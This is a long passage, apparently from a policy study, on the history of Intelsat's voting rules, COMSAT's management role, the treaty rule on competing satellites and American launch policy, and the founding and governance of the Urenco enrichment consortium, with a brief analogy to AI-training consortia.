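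| Governors in favour | Share of total vote | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| United States alone | 40 | Fails |
| United States and two others with 27 points | 67 | Fails, with only three governors |
| United States and three others with 20 points | 60 | Fails, below two-thirds |
| United States and at least three others with 27 points | 67 | Passes by weight |
| All 24 others, without the United States | 60 | Passes by number |
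| 22 of the 24 others | Under 60 | Passes by number |
| 21 of the 24 others | Under 60 | Fails |

The United States needed at least 26.7 more percentage points to reach the two-thirds required to pass anything by weighted vote, and it would probably have needed many more than three partners to get them. In the traffic estimates that Kuwait circulated, Britain had 10.3 per cent, Japan 5.0 and the Philippines 3.0, and every other partner had less than 3. If the United States had voted with its 31.6 per cent share from those estimates, it would have needed all ten of its largest partners to reach two-thirds.

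Blocking a decision was easier, but the United States could no longer do it alone. With 40 per cent of the vote, it could stop the others from reaching two-thirds by weight, since they had only 60 per cent. To block the second route as well, it needed at least three more governors to withhold their support. Abstaining or staying away had the same effect as voting against, because both routes counted only votes in favour.

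A walkout would not have helped the United States either. The Board could meet with a majority of governors holding two-thirds of the vote, or with all but three governors, whatever their share of the vote. Each governor had one vote on procedural questions. The chairman decided whether a question was procedural, but two-thirds of the governors present could overrule him.

These rules exactly met the main European demand of October 1968. Three governors could not impose a decision, because a weighted vote needed at least four to pass, and three could not block one, because all the other governors together could outvote them. The United States had hoped to give up either some of its votes or its veto, but it accepted limits on both. Its officials had considered a rule to prevent any two members from blocking a decision, and the final rules applied that limit to any three.

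The loss of its veto may have mattered less to the United States in practice than on paper. A proposal that only the United States opposed would pass, but American officials had always expected to find a few allies on important matters. The United States gave up more on everyday business, because COMSAT's majority was no longer enough and every substantive decision required a broad coalition.

### COMSAT's six-year contract

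The agreement kept COMSAT in charge of technical and operational management until February 1979, six years after the agreement entered into force. COMSAT worked under a contract with Intelsat and followed the Board's policies. It continued to negotiate and place satellite contracts.

The Board appointed a Secretary General, who took over the remaining administration and became Intelsat's legal representative. The Secretary General had to keep the Board informed about COMSAT's performance and could have a few technical staff to help. This gave the Board a second source of information about COMSAT, which the interim committee had lacked. But the Secretary General had no authority over the contractor, COMSAT, which answered directly to the Board. The Secretary General could attend COMSAT's major contract negotiations only as an observer, and Article XII expressly ruled out "a supervisory role".

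A Director General was to replace the Secretary General by 31 December 1976. COMSAT would then answer to the Board through the Director General for the last two years of its contract. The Board chose the Director General, subject to the Assembly's approval, but could dismiss him for cause on its own.

The members put off deciding how the permanent staff should be organised. The Board had to begin a study within a year, obtain reports from at least three management consultants in different parts of the world, and send its recommendations to the Assembly within four years. The Assembly then had another year to adopt a structure. On this timetable, the Director General could take office more than a year before the Assembly had to decide how his staff would be organised.

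COMSAT hoped to get work after 1979 through another clause, in Article XI, which required the Director General to contract out technical and operational functions "to the maximum extent practicable", with regard to cost and competence. Washburn, correcting the transcript of the interview with Seavey, described this as contracting out to COMSAT. However, the article named no company and allowed for contractors of various nationalities or a corporation owned by Intelsat. COMSAT could compete for the work on the strength of its experience, but the treaty did not reserve any for it.

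The treaty dropped the interim rule on spreading satellite contracts in line with quotas. It required open international tenders, with each contract going to the bidder that offered the best combination of quality, price and delivery. If bids were equally good, the award had to encourage worldwide competition. European firms could therefore compete for the work but were not guaranteed a share.

COMSAT's management contract outlasted American control of the votes. Cowhey and Aronson confirm in *The Great Satellite Shootout* that COMSAT managed Intelsat until 1979. Shifflet (1985) suggests in *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and INTELSAT* that losing its majority and its post as manager led COMSAT to look for revenue outside Intelsat. Shifflet dates the loss of the post to 1973, but COMSAT remained manager for another six years and had that time to prepare.

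### How far the American share fell

Article V tied each signatory's investment share to its percentage of all use of the satellites. The American share, which the interim agreement had kept above half, would now fall whenever traffic elsewhere grew faster than American traffic. The treaty's only lower limit on the American share was the 0.05 per cent minimum that applied to every signatory.

Washburn recalled that COMSAT had more than half of Intelsat's ownership and use during the talks. According to Shifflet, it lost its majority under the new terms. American officials had predicted in 1968 that the United States would keep more than a third of the votes for several years. Together these accounts suggest that the American share was between a third and a half when the permanent terms began, so the 40 per cent cap may have reduced COMSAT's vote by up to ten points at first, or not at all.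 The estimate of 31.6 per cent is lower, probably because it left out calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which counted towards votes under Article IX.

By 1985 the American share was 23 per cent, according to Cowhey and Aronson, so the cap no longer mattered. If its votes matched its investment, the United States would have needed at least three partners, together holding more than 10.3 percentage points of the vote, to block a decision. With fewer than three, the others could still have passed it by the second route. Tying shares automatically to use had reduced American voting power much further than the cap did.

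### Why the United States accepted dilution

The promise of 1964 explains why the talks took place when they did, but it explains less about their result. The United States had promised a conference and an effort to reach agreement, and the interim terms would have continued if it had rejected every proposal. It also had a veto over the new treaty, since acceptance required two-thirds of the quotas and COMSAT held more than half. But the promise made the interim terms harder to defend, since everyone had signed them on the understanding that they were temporary. American officials worried that Intelsat would look like an exclusive club and that countries outside it would stay away.

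A shrinking technical lead is a weaker explanation. In 1968 the other members still thought only COMSAT could run the system. The Office of Telecommunications Management noted that no country could set up a regional system without launch services, and advised refusing American launches to any satellite that conflicted with Intelsat's aims. European firms were winning more of the work on each new series, but that did not give Europe an independent system. The technical lead seems to account for what COMSAT kept, including six more years as manager.

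Fear of rival systems may still have influenced the Americans before any of those systems could compete. *Renegotiating the World Order* (Lipscy 2017) uses Intelsat as one of several cases for a theory that institutions change more readily when they face competition from other institutions. The Soviet Union was planning a system called Intersputnik, and France wanted to turn Intelsat into a loose federation of regional systems. American officials feared that a veto would alienate the Europeans and Latin Americans and discourage the Soviet bloc from joining. But almost every other member opposed the French plan, and European governments still wanted a global system. The threat of rivals gave the Americans a reason to make concessions, but it was probably too weak to force them to.

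Two studies explain the renegotiation by factors other than votes. Levy (1975), in *INTELSAT*, argues that as new uses for satellites appeared, a single agency could no longer consider all the political interests involved. This explains the decision to tolerate other systems better than it explains the details of Article IX. Wasserman (1979), in *Satellite communications*, argues that by 1971 control of the technology mattered less politically to the United States and its partners, because they had already developed satellites fast enough to forestall rivals and had protected their existing interests. That would explain why the United States gave up control.

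The explanation for the compromise with the most direct evidence is that the United States expected its share of Intelsat's use to fall. Washburn told Seavey that COMSAT knew American traffic would grow more slowly than the total for other countries, and that its managers had this in mind when they compromised. Officials expected the same in 1968. The United States had itself proposed to tie investment to use, which would end its majority if the forecasts were right. Accepting a cap of 40 per cent therefore gave up fairly little, because it limited votes that the United States expected to lose anyway.

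The United States gave up its veto because its officials thought too many governments would refuse to sign a permanent agreement that included it. Traffic explains this loss less well. A simple two-thirds rule would have let the United States block decisions alone for as long as it held more than a third of the votes, and its officials expected that to last for several years.

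## Intelsat's rule on competing satellites, 1971 to 2001

Intelsat's members paid for its satellites together, so if a few heavy users moved their traffic to other satellites, the remaining members would have to cover the same costs with fewer calls. Article XIV of the 1971 agreement allowed members to set up their own satellites for international traffic outside Intelsat, called separate systems, but they had to consult the organisation first.

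The text in the United Nations Treaty Series applied different tests to different uses.

| Use of the separate satellites | Who gave the findings | What they examined |
|---|---|---|
| A member's domestic public traffic | Board of Governors | Technical compatibility |
| International public traffic | Assembly of Parties, advised by the Board | Technical compatibility, economic harm, direct links between members |
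| Specialised services, such as navigation or weather | Assembly of Parties, advised by the Board | Technical compatibility |
| National security only | Nobody | Nothing |

Under Article XIV(d), a member planning separate satellites for international telephone calls, telex or television had to give the Assembly all the relevant information, through the Board, before establishing, acquiring or using them. The Assembly then considered whether the satellites would interfere with Intelsat's radio frequencies and orbital positions, cause Intelsat "significant economic harm", or prejudice direct links between members through Intelsat. It had six months to answer, and could answer only "in the form of recommendations".

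The agreement did not define "significant economic harm". The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) later looked for guidance in the negotiating record and found only that "significant" was a compromise between "substantial" and "any", according to extracts from its 1985 order on the website of JAXA, Japan's space agency.

The article was also vague about timing. A member had to consult before it set up its system, but Hadar (1991), in *Coordination of a Separate Communications Satellite System Under the INTELSAT Agreements*, points out that the article did not specify when consultation had to begin. A government could therefore begin consulting with a finished design and much of the money spent. Intelsat's Director General argued in 1984 that a member had to consult by the time it was preparing to invite bids from manufacturers, because after that it could hardly act on the Assembly's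 advice.

A member that consulted Intelsat and then ignored its recommendation faced no set penalty. The Assembly could expel a government that broke its obligations, and an arbitration tribunal could give a binding ruling on a legal dispute, but members were not obliged to follow a recommendation. Schwartz (1986), in *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?*, reports that Intelsat, the American government and Intelsat's would-be competitors all agreed on this. Intelsat maintained only that a member had to consider the advice in good faith and explain any decision to reject it.

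### How the ban became a consultation

The dispute over separate satellite systems began in the 1964 talks. Hadar says the United States withdrew a draft clause on them after European negotiators said they would not take part in any such system. Hadar regards the Europeans' statement as a rhetorical argument that left them free to build one later. According to Schwartz, the negotiators settled for a preamble that favoured a single system and for verbal assurances that members would use only Intelsat's satellites.

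By late 1968 most members of Intelsat's interim committee supported a right to build domestic or regional satellites after consultation. Western European governments had proposed defining a regional system as one serving a single country, or a compact group of countries with economic or cultural ties. Memoranda in the National Archives' *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968* (1968) show that American officials disagreed about how to respond. COMSAT's chief negotiator, John Johnson, recommended voting for the European proposal. The Office of Telecommunications Management wanted to vote against it, because it expected heavy users to design satellites for their own needs and serve smaller countries only when it suited them. The office had tried for some time to find a definition of a regional system that would prevent this, but had failed.

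France objected to the European definition for the opposite reason. A French foreign ministry official told the American embassy that it was too restrictive, since any satellite in stationary orbit covers only part of the earth and is therefore regional. On that view, almost any satellite could have counted as regional, including one that linked France with Africa and Quebec.

At the 1969 conference, the United States proposed that members use only Intelsat's satellites for international public traffic. A group led by France refused to give Intelsat a monopoly. Schwartz attributes the refusal to concern about national control of communications and a belief that Intelsat awarded too few contracts outside the United States. In the autumn, the United States agreed to accept regional systems if two-thirds of the Assembly found that they would do no technical or economic harm. Under the final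 article, the Assembly still examined such systems, but its findings were only recommendations.

Even France and Japan, which supported regional systems, said that such systems should not compete with Intelsat. Japan proposed the test on direct links, which Schwartz interprets as a guard against rival blocs whose members could not reach one another. France also objected to the word "single" in the preamble, and the Americans replied that it meant only that there was one global system. Hadar concludes that the wording, which had once meant the world's only satellite system, now meant the only one with global coverage.

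### American rockets as the sanction

The Assembly could only advise, but for most of the 1970s a Western government that wanted a communications satellite in geostationary orbit needed an American rocket to launch it. The Office of Telecommunications Management wanted the United States to refuse to launch satellites that conflicted with Intelsat's aims. It warned that launching a domestic satellite for Canada outside Intelsat would set a precedent, and that the French would immediately ask NASA for the same treatment.

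The State Department was meanwhile using launches to bargain for European money. President Nixon wanted Western Europe to help pay for the post-Apollo programme, which included the future Space Shuttle. European governments could afford this more easily if they stopped developing their own launcher, but then they would depend on American ones. In October 1970 U. Alexis Johnson, the senior State Department official who had also handled disputes within the Intelsat delegation, told them that the United States would launch their satellites for payment if they contributed substantially to the programme. It would launch communications satellites too, however it had voted in Intelsat, unless Intelsat made a negative finding.

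COMSAT objected, and in January 1971 Johnson narrowed the promise in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*. The draft of Article XIV left open what would happen if neither side won two-thirds of the Assembly. The American delegation held that a proposal without a two-thirds vote in favour had failed, and Johnson adopted this view. The United States would promise launches in advance only for systems that had won such a vote.

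The change greatly reduced the number of opponents needed to put a launch in doubt. If all 79 member states voted, a two-thirds majority was 53 votes. The Europeans could reasonably have read the October offer to mean that the promise lapsed only if 53 governments voted against a European satellite. Under the January terms, 27 opposing votes were enough, because they would leave at most 52 in favour.

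Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" that a proposal would win two-thirds of the Assembly's votes if the United States said the proposal would do significant harm. The United States had one vote in the Assembly, like every other member, so Johnson was relying on its influence over other governments. Johnson also planned to ask the Europeans which satellites they might want launched over the next decade, and to tell them in advance how the United States would vote on each.

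The letter was addressed to COMSAT's president, Joseph Charyk, whose office had supplied most of its wording. Johnson wrote in his covering note that the letter used the language Charyk had passed on the day before, with slight revisions. COMSAT thus helped write the government's terms for launching rival satellites, although it had a commercial interest in keeping them out of orbit. The final treaty kept the ambiguous sentence about findings, so the American interpretation of it still mattered.

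France and West Germany had already encountered the policy. They were developing Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites that Badenoch, in *The unfinished Symphonie*, describes as initially designed to compete with Intelsat. In October 1968 NASA told the French that it could launch Symphonie as an experiment. The French foreign ministry welcomed the reply but regretted the narrow American definition of an experimental satellite, which seemed to exclude even regular government traffic. The American embassy doubted that France had decided what Symphonie was for. French officials had at various times suggested television for Europe, links with French-speaking countries, educational broadcasts to Quebec and data from the launch site in French Guiana.

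Symphonie's two satellites went into orbit from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975. NASA's contract limited them to experimental and humanitarian use and ruled out commercial service. Hadar notes that Intelsat's interim committee had approved the Symphonie programme in December 1971, so the United States, which owned the rocket, imposed the restriction itself and not because Intelsat had refused approval.

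### How far this explains Ariane

European ministers agreed in July 1973 to develop the Ariane rocket, which first flew in December 1979. The dates support part of the common explanation that American launch policy drove Europe to build it, because the ministers already knew about the January 1971 terms and the restrictions on Symphonie. Johnson's letter also suggests that the terms affected the Europeans' decision about whether to put their launcher money into the American programme, since a guarantee that depended on a vote in the Assembly was a weak reason to give up their own rocket.

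But several European governments had already set up the European Launcher Development Organisation in 1962, two years before the first Intelsat agreement, and they still wanted a launcher after it failed. A launcher would also create work for European industry and let Europe launch other kinds of satellite. The American terms therefore cannot explain why Europe started building rockets, but they probably help explain why it tried again after an expensive failure, since they supported the French argument that a country without a launcher could not decide how to use its own satellites.

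Once Ariane was flying, the United States could no longer stop a European satellite system by refusing to launch it. Intelsat itself relied increasingly on Ariane, especially after the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 (Rein and Frank 1989, *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*). Limits on AI training outside a consortium would face the same difficulty if they depended on one member's control of a chokepoint, because using that control gives others a reason to develop an alternative.

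### Approval case by case

In 1974 the Assembly approved the first system to go through Article XIV, the American MARISAT, which provided radio links to ships. It approved a European regional system in 1979 and later approved expansions of it. It also approved the Arab League's ARABSAT, neighbouring countries' use of Indonesia's PALAPA satellites, and Algeria's use of the Soviet-led Intersputnik. In the early 1980s American and Canadian companies obtained approval to use domestic satellites for some traffic across their border.

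In 1977, Intelsat's Board adopted a procedure for assessing economic harm. A member had to list the services, users and traffic it expected to carry. Intelsat then compared its future costs and charges with and without that traffic. It also looked at the effects on its planning and on members' investment shares. The procedure did not specify how large an increase in charges would count as significant.

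Most applicants succeeded by showing that Intelsat would not have carried much of the traffic anyway. The European system covered short distances that landlines already served. ARABSAT's traffic would otherwise have gone by land. PALAPA linked remote places where a connection to Intelsat would have been uneconomical. Intelsat saw an advantage in letting others take the early risk on new business services in Europe, since it could enter the market later if demand appeared.

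Each of these decisions was reasonable on its own, but the procedure set no limit on the total traffic Intelsat could lose. In the mid-1980s, Intelsat's Director General tried to tighten the test by proposing a sequence of five questions, including whether Intelsat could provide the service itself and how much traffic it would lose. The Board did not adopt the proposal at its June 1985 meeting. The United States preferred to keep the flexible procedure, and by then it had a practical reason to, since it was about to propose its own systems to compete with Intelsat.

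### The American reversal

Between March 1983 and May 1984, five American companies applied to the FCC to run private international satellites. Four of them, Orion, International Satellite, RCA Americom and Cygnus, wanted to serve mainly the North Atlantic, where Intelsat carried much of its traffic. The fifth, Pan American Satellite (PanAmSat), proposed to connect Latin America with the eastern United States, Spain and Portugal, and to sell domestic service within Latin American countries.

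On 28 November 1984 President Reagan determined that satellite systems separate from Intelsat were in the national interest. His administration expected competition to lower prices and bring new services, but it attached two conditions intended to protect Intelsat. Operators could offer capacity only by sale or long-term lease, and customers could not connect it to public switched networks, the ordinary telephone and telex systems. A bank could link its New York and London offices by private satellite, for example, but the public could not make ordinary calls to London that way.

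The FCC adopted these limits on 25 July 1985. Private circuits could not reach the public network through an office switchboard, or through a computer that stored messages and sent them on. Customers who connected a private circuit to a switchboard had to set the switchboard to block calls between the circuit and the public network, and a company officer had to certify this under oath. The FCC depended on other governments to enforce the limits abroad, so it required the satellite companies to include the ban in their agreements with foreign telephone authorities.

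The FCC also had to define significant economic harm. It compared Intelsat's expected long-term return on capital with the return on a risk-free investment and the return investors could get on a comparable use of their money. Suppose, for example, that these were 8 and 12 per cent. If competition reduced Intelsat's return to 10 per cent, the FCC would call this economic harm, but not significant harm. Below 8 per cent the harm could be significant, since Intelsat would find it hard to raise capital. The order expressly treats significant harm as less severe than a threat to Intelsat's existence, although Rein and Frank say that the FCC would have worried only about such a threat.

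A regulator in the country proposing the competing satellites had thus supplied a definition that the treaty lacked. Other members could use a different definition in the Assembly, but the Assembly's findings would still be advisory.

The FCC conditionally approved three applications and gave the other two companies thirty days to make theirs comply with international radio rules. Each approved company still needed at least one foreign government to authorise its service and to join the United States in consulting Intelsat, as JAXA's extract from the order's conclusion shows. The FCC would not license a launch until the State Department confirmed that this had happened. The need for a foreign partner was a substantial obstacle, because foreign telephone authorities were often Intelsat signatories with money invested in the system the newcomers wanted to compete with.

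### The legal arguments

Orion and Cygnus argued that the economic test did not apply to them because leasing satellite capacity to selected companies was not a "public" service, so only technical compatibility mattered. Intelsat replied that the agreement's definition of public services expressly included leased circuits. The State Department's legal adviser also rejected the argument, because allowing separate systems regardless of the economic harm to Intelsat would go against the agreement's purpose. Accepting the argument would also have made Article XIV(d) easy to evade, since a company could have carried much the same traffic under a different kind of contract.

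The other companies accepted the test and argued that they would pass it. International Satellite estimated that in five to seven years it would take just over 3 per cent of Intelsat's traffic, which was growing by about 16 per cent a year. The administration relied on its ban on public connections. It estimated that public switched services produced more than 80 per cent of Intelsat's traffic, and Rein and Frank cite an estimate that the ban would protect 90 per cent of Intelsat's revenue.

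COMSAT replied that the proposals had to be judged together, because all the planned American satellites would almost triple the capacity on Intelsat's transatlantic routes and other countries might follow. It also argued that the corporations the newcomers were courting generated nearly 60 per cent of international communications revenue, so Intelsat could still lose its best customers even if public traffic was protected. These figures do not contradict one another, because they measure different things. A bank might make most of its calls over the public network today and move many of them to private circuits once these became cheap.

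Intelsat was exposed to this kind of competition because Article V required it to charge everyone the same rate for the same type of service. Suppose a circuit costs 60 on busy routes and 140 on quiet ones, and three-quarters of circuits are on busy routes. A uniform price of 80 then covers the total cost. If a rival charges 70 on the busy routes and takes half of their traffic, Intelsat must raise its price to 92, assuming its costs per circuit stay the same. The remaining customers on busy routes then have even more reason to leave, and the countries on quiet routes, many of them poor, pay more.

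The Washington lawyers Rein and Frank made the broadest legal case against the American policy. Rein had been a State Department official from 1970 to 1973. Article XIV(a) required members to act consistently with the principles in the preamble, which included a single global system and service to all areas of the world. In their view, a government that consulted the Assembly was still bound by that duty. They thought another member could take the United States to binding arbitration, where the tribunal would not have to defer to the American view of economic harm. They also thought the United States could not plead that circumstances had changed, because under international law this would at most allow it to leave the treaty, which it could already do on three months' notice.

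They also relied on American law. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 allowed additional satellite systems only if they met unique government needs or were otherwise "required in the national interest". In 1988 a federal appeals court applied this strictly to a satellite link between the United States and Jamaica. The FCC had approved the link because Intelsat's service cost more, but the court held that a higher price alone did not make Intelsat uneconomical. The court was stricter than Intelsat's own Assembly, which had approved the link a year earlier.

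The US government could answer that Congress had supported its policy. A 1985 law endorsed separate systems that met the President's conditions, although it also told the government to avoid economic harm to Intelsat. The government's strongest argument internationally was that the negotiators had refused to ban separate systems and had given the Assembly only an advisory role. Article XIV(d) would have had little purpose if the preamble's general aims already prohibited competition.

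Rein and Frank's reading of economic harm also goes too far. They count intense price competition on busy routes, or a substantial loss of traffic, as significant harm whatever Intelsat's profits. The negotiators wrote "significant" harm rather than "any" harm, so they must have expected Intelsat to bear some losses. The negotiating records give the United States less support on the kind of competition it authorised. The negotiators had in mind regional systems at the edges of the network, and the countries that wanted those systems had said that the systems should not compete with Intelsat. The United States had the better argument on the wording of Article XIV(d) but not on its purpose.

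Neither argument changed much in practice. Rein and Frank reported in 1989 that Intelsat had never refused a request under Article XIV(d). By 1991, according to Hadar, it had made one negative finding on economic harm, against Orion. PanAmSat's first satellite had been in orbit since June 1988, launched by an Ariane rocket.

### Cables, privatisation and ITSO

The treaty rule covered only satellites, so a member could lay a cable under the Atlantic without consulting Intelsat. This had mattered little while national regulators decided how much traffic went by cable and how much by satellite. Under a policy called balanced loading, the FCC required American carriers, mainly AT&T, to activate one satellite circuit for each cable circuit they used. It also approved charges that let COMSAT recover its full share of Intelsat's costs. Unlike Article XIV, these domestic rules guaranteed Intelsat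 traffic from its largest member.

The FCC dismantled the restrictions on undersea cables as it moved towards competition. From 1984 it approved optical-fibre cables across the Atlantic and the Pacific with far more capacity than forecasters thought necessary, and it allowed private investors to build others. It abolished balanced loading in 1988, the year the first transatlantic fibre cable opened. Fibre could carry telephone calls between any two places with good connections on land, so satellites kept a clear advantage mainly for remote places and for broadcasting to many points at once. The limits on private satellites were meant to protect Intelsat's telephone traffic, but cables could compete for that traffic.

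American regulators relaxed the limits on private satellites during the 1990s. Intelsat then faced rivals on its profitable routes while its own rules still required uniform charges and collective decisions. Its competitors complained because it had immunities and tax exemptions under the treaty, and because many of its owners were the telephone authorities that controlled access to national markets.

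The United States had once used its rockets to protect Intelsat from rivals, but in 2000 Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which made Intelsat's full access to the American market depend on privatisation on terms that favoured competition. In July 2001 the members transferred the satellites and other assets to a private company, and the signatories received shares in it. Five years later the company bought PanAmSat.

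The intergovernmental organisation survived as ITSO, without satellites of its own. Its task was to supervise the promises the company had made in a contract with ITSO: to maintain global coverage, offer access without discrimination and keep serving countries that depended on its satellites. ITSO held no shares in the company and had no seat in its management, so it had no vote when SES bought Intelsat in July 2025. It had to rely on the contract and on the governments that licensed the satellites to hold the new owner to these promises.

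## Urenco: three governments and one enrichment company

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands divided Urenco equally, whereas Intelsat tied a member's votes to its investment and later to its use of the satellites. All three countries were already developing gas centrifuges when they jointly announced that their ministers would meet in The Hague on 25 November 1968 to discuss working together (Hansard, 1968). Each had its own technology, so they had to decide what each programme was worth and whose machines to build.

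### Secrecy before partnership

The United States had already pressed the three governments to coordinate their policies on the centrifuge. Burr (2015), a historian at the National Security Archive in Washington, traces this to a study that the company Union Carbide completed for the US Atomic Energy Commission in February 1960. Union Carbide concluded that a country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant and enrich enough uranium for a few bombs. The plant would need about four megawatts of power, while gaseous diffusion, the older enrichment method, took hundreds or thousands. The company estimated that an industrial country such as West Germany could produce weapons-grade uranium in about five years, and that a country with little industry could do so in about eight with outside help.

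American officials therefore asked the three governments to keep new centrifuge research secret. Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, doubted that this would work. He thought German companies would suspect the United States of protecting its monopoly on reactor fuel. They would have had some reason to suspect this, since the commission's chairman, John McCone, suggested flooding the market with cheap American fuel to discourage new producers.

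The West German government worried instead that secret nuclear research would look like work on a bomb. It also could not legally classify research that was public in Britain or the Netherlands. Britain had already classified its own work. In October 1960 West Germany announced that it would do the same, and the Netherlands followed early in 1961. This unwritten understanding, which became known as the "gentlemen's agreement", covered only new developments because German scientists had already published a good deal.

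The decision hindered research. Bannink, of the Dutch anti-nuclear research group Laka, reports in a 2020 history of Urenco that the foundation running the Dutch project gave up the project because it did not want to do secret work. Secrecy also meant that the three countries needed an agreement on how to protect their results before they could compare them.

### Reasons to pool the work

Western Europe depended on the United States for enriched uranium. According to Bannink, the American government did not allow its customers to reprocess fuel made from American-enriched uranium, which was nearly all the fuel they had. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel, and European governments wanted the plutonium for a new type of reactor. If they enriched their own uranium, they could decide for themselves whether to reprocess the fuel.

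Each country's own market was too small to support a competitive plant, and costs were rising. West Germany spent 30 million marks on enrichment research between 1958 and 1967, and 104 million over the next three years. The Dutch had planned a test plant of about 140 centrifuges but could afford only 70.

Britain also had a diplomatic motive. *Spinning into Europe* (2002), a study based on British official documents, argues that Harold Wilson's government used the centrifuge to support its attempt to join the Common Market. The government hoped that limiting its partners to West Germany and the Netherlands would weaken France's leading position in Europe and its ties with West Germany. It was prepared to accept serious friction with the United States to achieve this.

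That friction was likely because the British centrifuge was partly American. *Hybrid knowledge* (Krige, 2012) describes how American and British engineers developed a gas centrifuge together during the 1960s. In January 1969, a member of parliament asked how the European plans fitted with Britain's nuclear defence agreement with the United States. The technology minister, Tony Benn, replied that there was no direct relationship. He said the agreement mainly concerned weapons, although confidential talks with American officials on civil nuclear matters did take place (Hansard, 1969). His reply left open how much American knowledge Britain might be bringing to its new partners.

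The partnership also made German enrichment easier for other countries to accept. The Dutch Communist Party had been warning since 1960 that centrifuge research would help West Germany build a bomb. In March 1969 the three governments agreed that each would have its own pilot plant, but they put the German one in the Netherlands for political reasons. A British minister later told parliament that international collaboration in such a sensitive field was "in itself a valuable assurance against misuse" (Hansard, 1972). On this view, partners who worked in the same plants and shared the same secrets would notice if one of them began to misuse the technology.

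Italy and Belgium also expressed interest in joining, according to Hansard (1970). Neither became a partner, and both later invested in the French-led company Eurodif.

### The terms of the Treaty of Almelo

Ministers signed the treaty on 4 March 1970, and it took effect on 19 July 1971. The treaty, published by Her Majesty's Stationery Office as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), begins with a duty to collaborate. The governments had to promote joint companies that would build and run enrichment plants commercially. Each government, or a commercial body it named, had the right to an equal interest in those companies.

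Article III stopped the partner governments from competing with their joint company. They could not exploit the centrifuge commercially outside the partnership or help anyone else do so. A government that wanted to start a new commercial research programme had to offer it to the company first, and could go ahead alone only if the company had not accepted within four months. The government then had to offer the company the results for four months before using them itself.

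The article also protected customers in the three countries. If the company did not want to build the extra capacity needed to fill an order from one country, that country could make it build the capacity by paying whatever part of the cost the others would not. A partner could therefore obtain fuel for its own reactors without persuading the other two that the investment was worthwhile.

The three countries owned equal shares of the joint company, but their royalties would depend on their technical contributions. Each government had to license its existing inventions to the company free of charge. A group of three experts, one from each country, would then judge how much each national programme had contributed to the first joint plant design and set a royalty for the company to pay. For example, if the company built plants worth 600 million on that design and the royalty was 2 per cent,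 it would pay 12 million. A country that had contributed half of the design would receive 6 million, but it would still own one-third of the company and have one of the three votes. New inventions from the joint research belonged to the company.

In Article VI, the peaceful-use pledge, the governments promised that nothing from the collaboration would help a state without nuclear weapons to acquire them. The treaty expressly included West Germany and the Netherlands among such states. The governments also promised that the joint companies would not produce weapons-grade uranium for bombs.

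Britain already had nuclear weapons, so the first promise did not cover its weapons programme. Bannink points out that Britain could legally take low-enriched uranium from a Urenco plant and enrich it further elsewhere for weapons. The British government said that if it ever did this, it would use only uranium from its own plant at Capenhurst. The treaty therefore restrained Britain less than it restrained the company and the two partners without nuclear weapons.

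The governments relied mainly on existing safeguards to check compliance. Euratom's inspectors covered West Germany and the Netherlands. Britain had not yet joined Euratom, so it used its own accounting system, and the partners could visit one another to check that both systems worked. Any obligations to the International Atomic Energy Agency also applied. For secret material, the three governments agreed to follow common minimum standards and to report losses promptly, but each kept sole responsibility for investigating and prosecuting leaks on its own territory.

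A partner could leave by giving a year's notice once the treaty had been in force for ten years, which made July 1982 the earliest possible exit. Leaving would end a government's duty to collaborate, but the promises on weapons, safeguards and secrecy would continue to bind all the partners, including the one that left, until the governments agreed on something to replace them.

### The company and the committee

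The Joint Committee of the three governments makes every decision unanimously, and its chair changes each year. According to Urenco, the company's executives meet the committee periodically. The committee stays out of daily operations but has considerable power over the company's business.

| Matter | What the company does | What the Joint Committee does |
|---|---|---|
| Running plants, finding customers | Decides | Has no daily role |
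| Siting a major plant | Proposes | Approves |
| Changing the owners | Shareholders propose | Decides whether the change can go ahead |
| Exporting enriched uranium or equipment from the three countries | Negotiates the contract | Decides |
| Sending centrifuge information abroad or licensing it | Proposes | Decides |
| Safeguards and secrecy | Complies | Decides |
| Research | Runs the programme | Approves programmes that the governments jointly fund |

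The committee can also issue binding directives to the company within these areas. While the company was building its first 350 tonnes of yearly capacity, the committee had to approve the costliest clauses of the main contracts between the joint companies too. (One tonne here means 1,000 separative work units.)

The unanimity rule lets each government veto any new decision, but none can reverse an earlier decision alone, because a directive to stop an approved export also needs three votes. A government that objects to an export therefore has to veto it before it is approved. If it loses an argument about what the treaty means, it can ask for arbitration, but another partner can block that on security grounds.

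Urenco's shares belong to companies that the governments either own or have named. The Dutch and German thirds developed in opposite directions. The Dutch state held 55 per cent of the Dutch partner, UCN, and five industrial companies, including Shell and Philips, held the rest. These companies lost faith in the project in 1976 and refused to invest more. The state paid for the expansion alone, which reduced the companies' holding to 1.1 per cent. It bought that remainder in 2009.

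West Germany subsidised the technology but named a company, Uranit, as its partner. Uranit's owners therefore held the German third of Urenco, which is now split equally between the utilities RWE and E.ON. The treaty allowed this because it required only that each country's chosen body have an equal interest.

### Three national plants and one sales office

Joint ownership changed little at first. The partners formed Urenco Ltd to sell enrichment for all three countries and a German company, Centec, to coordinate research. But the plants remained more or less national until 1993, as did the centrifuges in the early years. The Dutch pilot plant at Almelo opened in November 1970 with a capacity of 25 tonnes. The German plant opened on the same site in October 1972 with a capacity of 5 tonnes, and the British opened a 14-tonne plant at Capenhurst the same year.

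The Dutch at first had a reputation for the best centrifuge design. Bannink reports that all 70 centrifuges in their test plant failed at once, probably on 17 December 1968, weeks after the ministers were due to meet in The Hague. The Dutch government did not tell its future partners. In 1973 Centec's evaluation committee rejected the Dutch design, and Almelo continued with German machines made to German specifications. The treaty softened the loss by letting the Dutch keep their plant, their third of the business and the right to use the German machine.

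Commercial plants opened at Capenhurst and Almelo in the autumn of 1977, when the world could already enrich about twice as much uranium as it needed. Hansard (1980) gives Urenco's total capacity as about 460 tonnes a year. By then the company had delivered fuel only to its three home countries. It did not make a profit until 1983, and the governments had paid most of the cost of research and construction. It then gained customers because centrifuges used much less electricity than American diffusion plants, and because the United States failed to replace those plants. Its share of the world market rose from 7 per cent in 1985 to 29 per cent in 2011.

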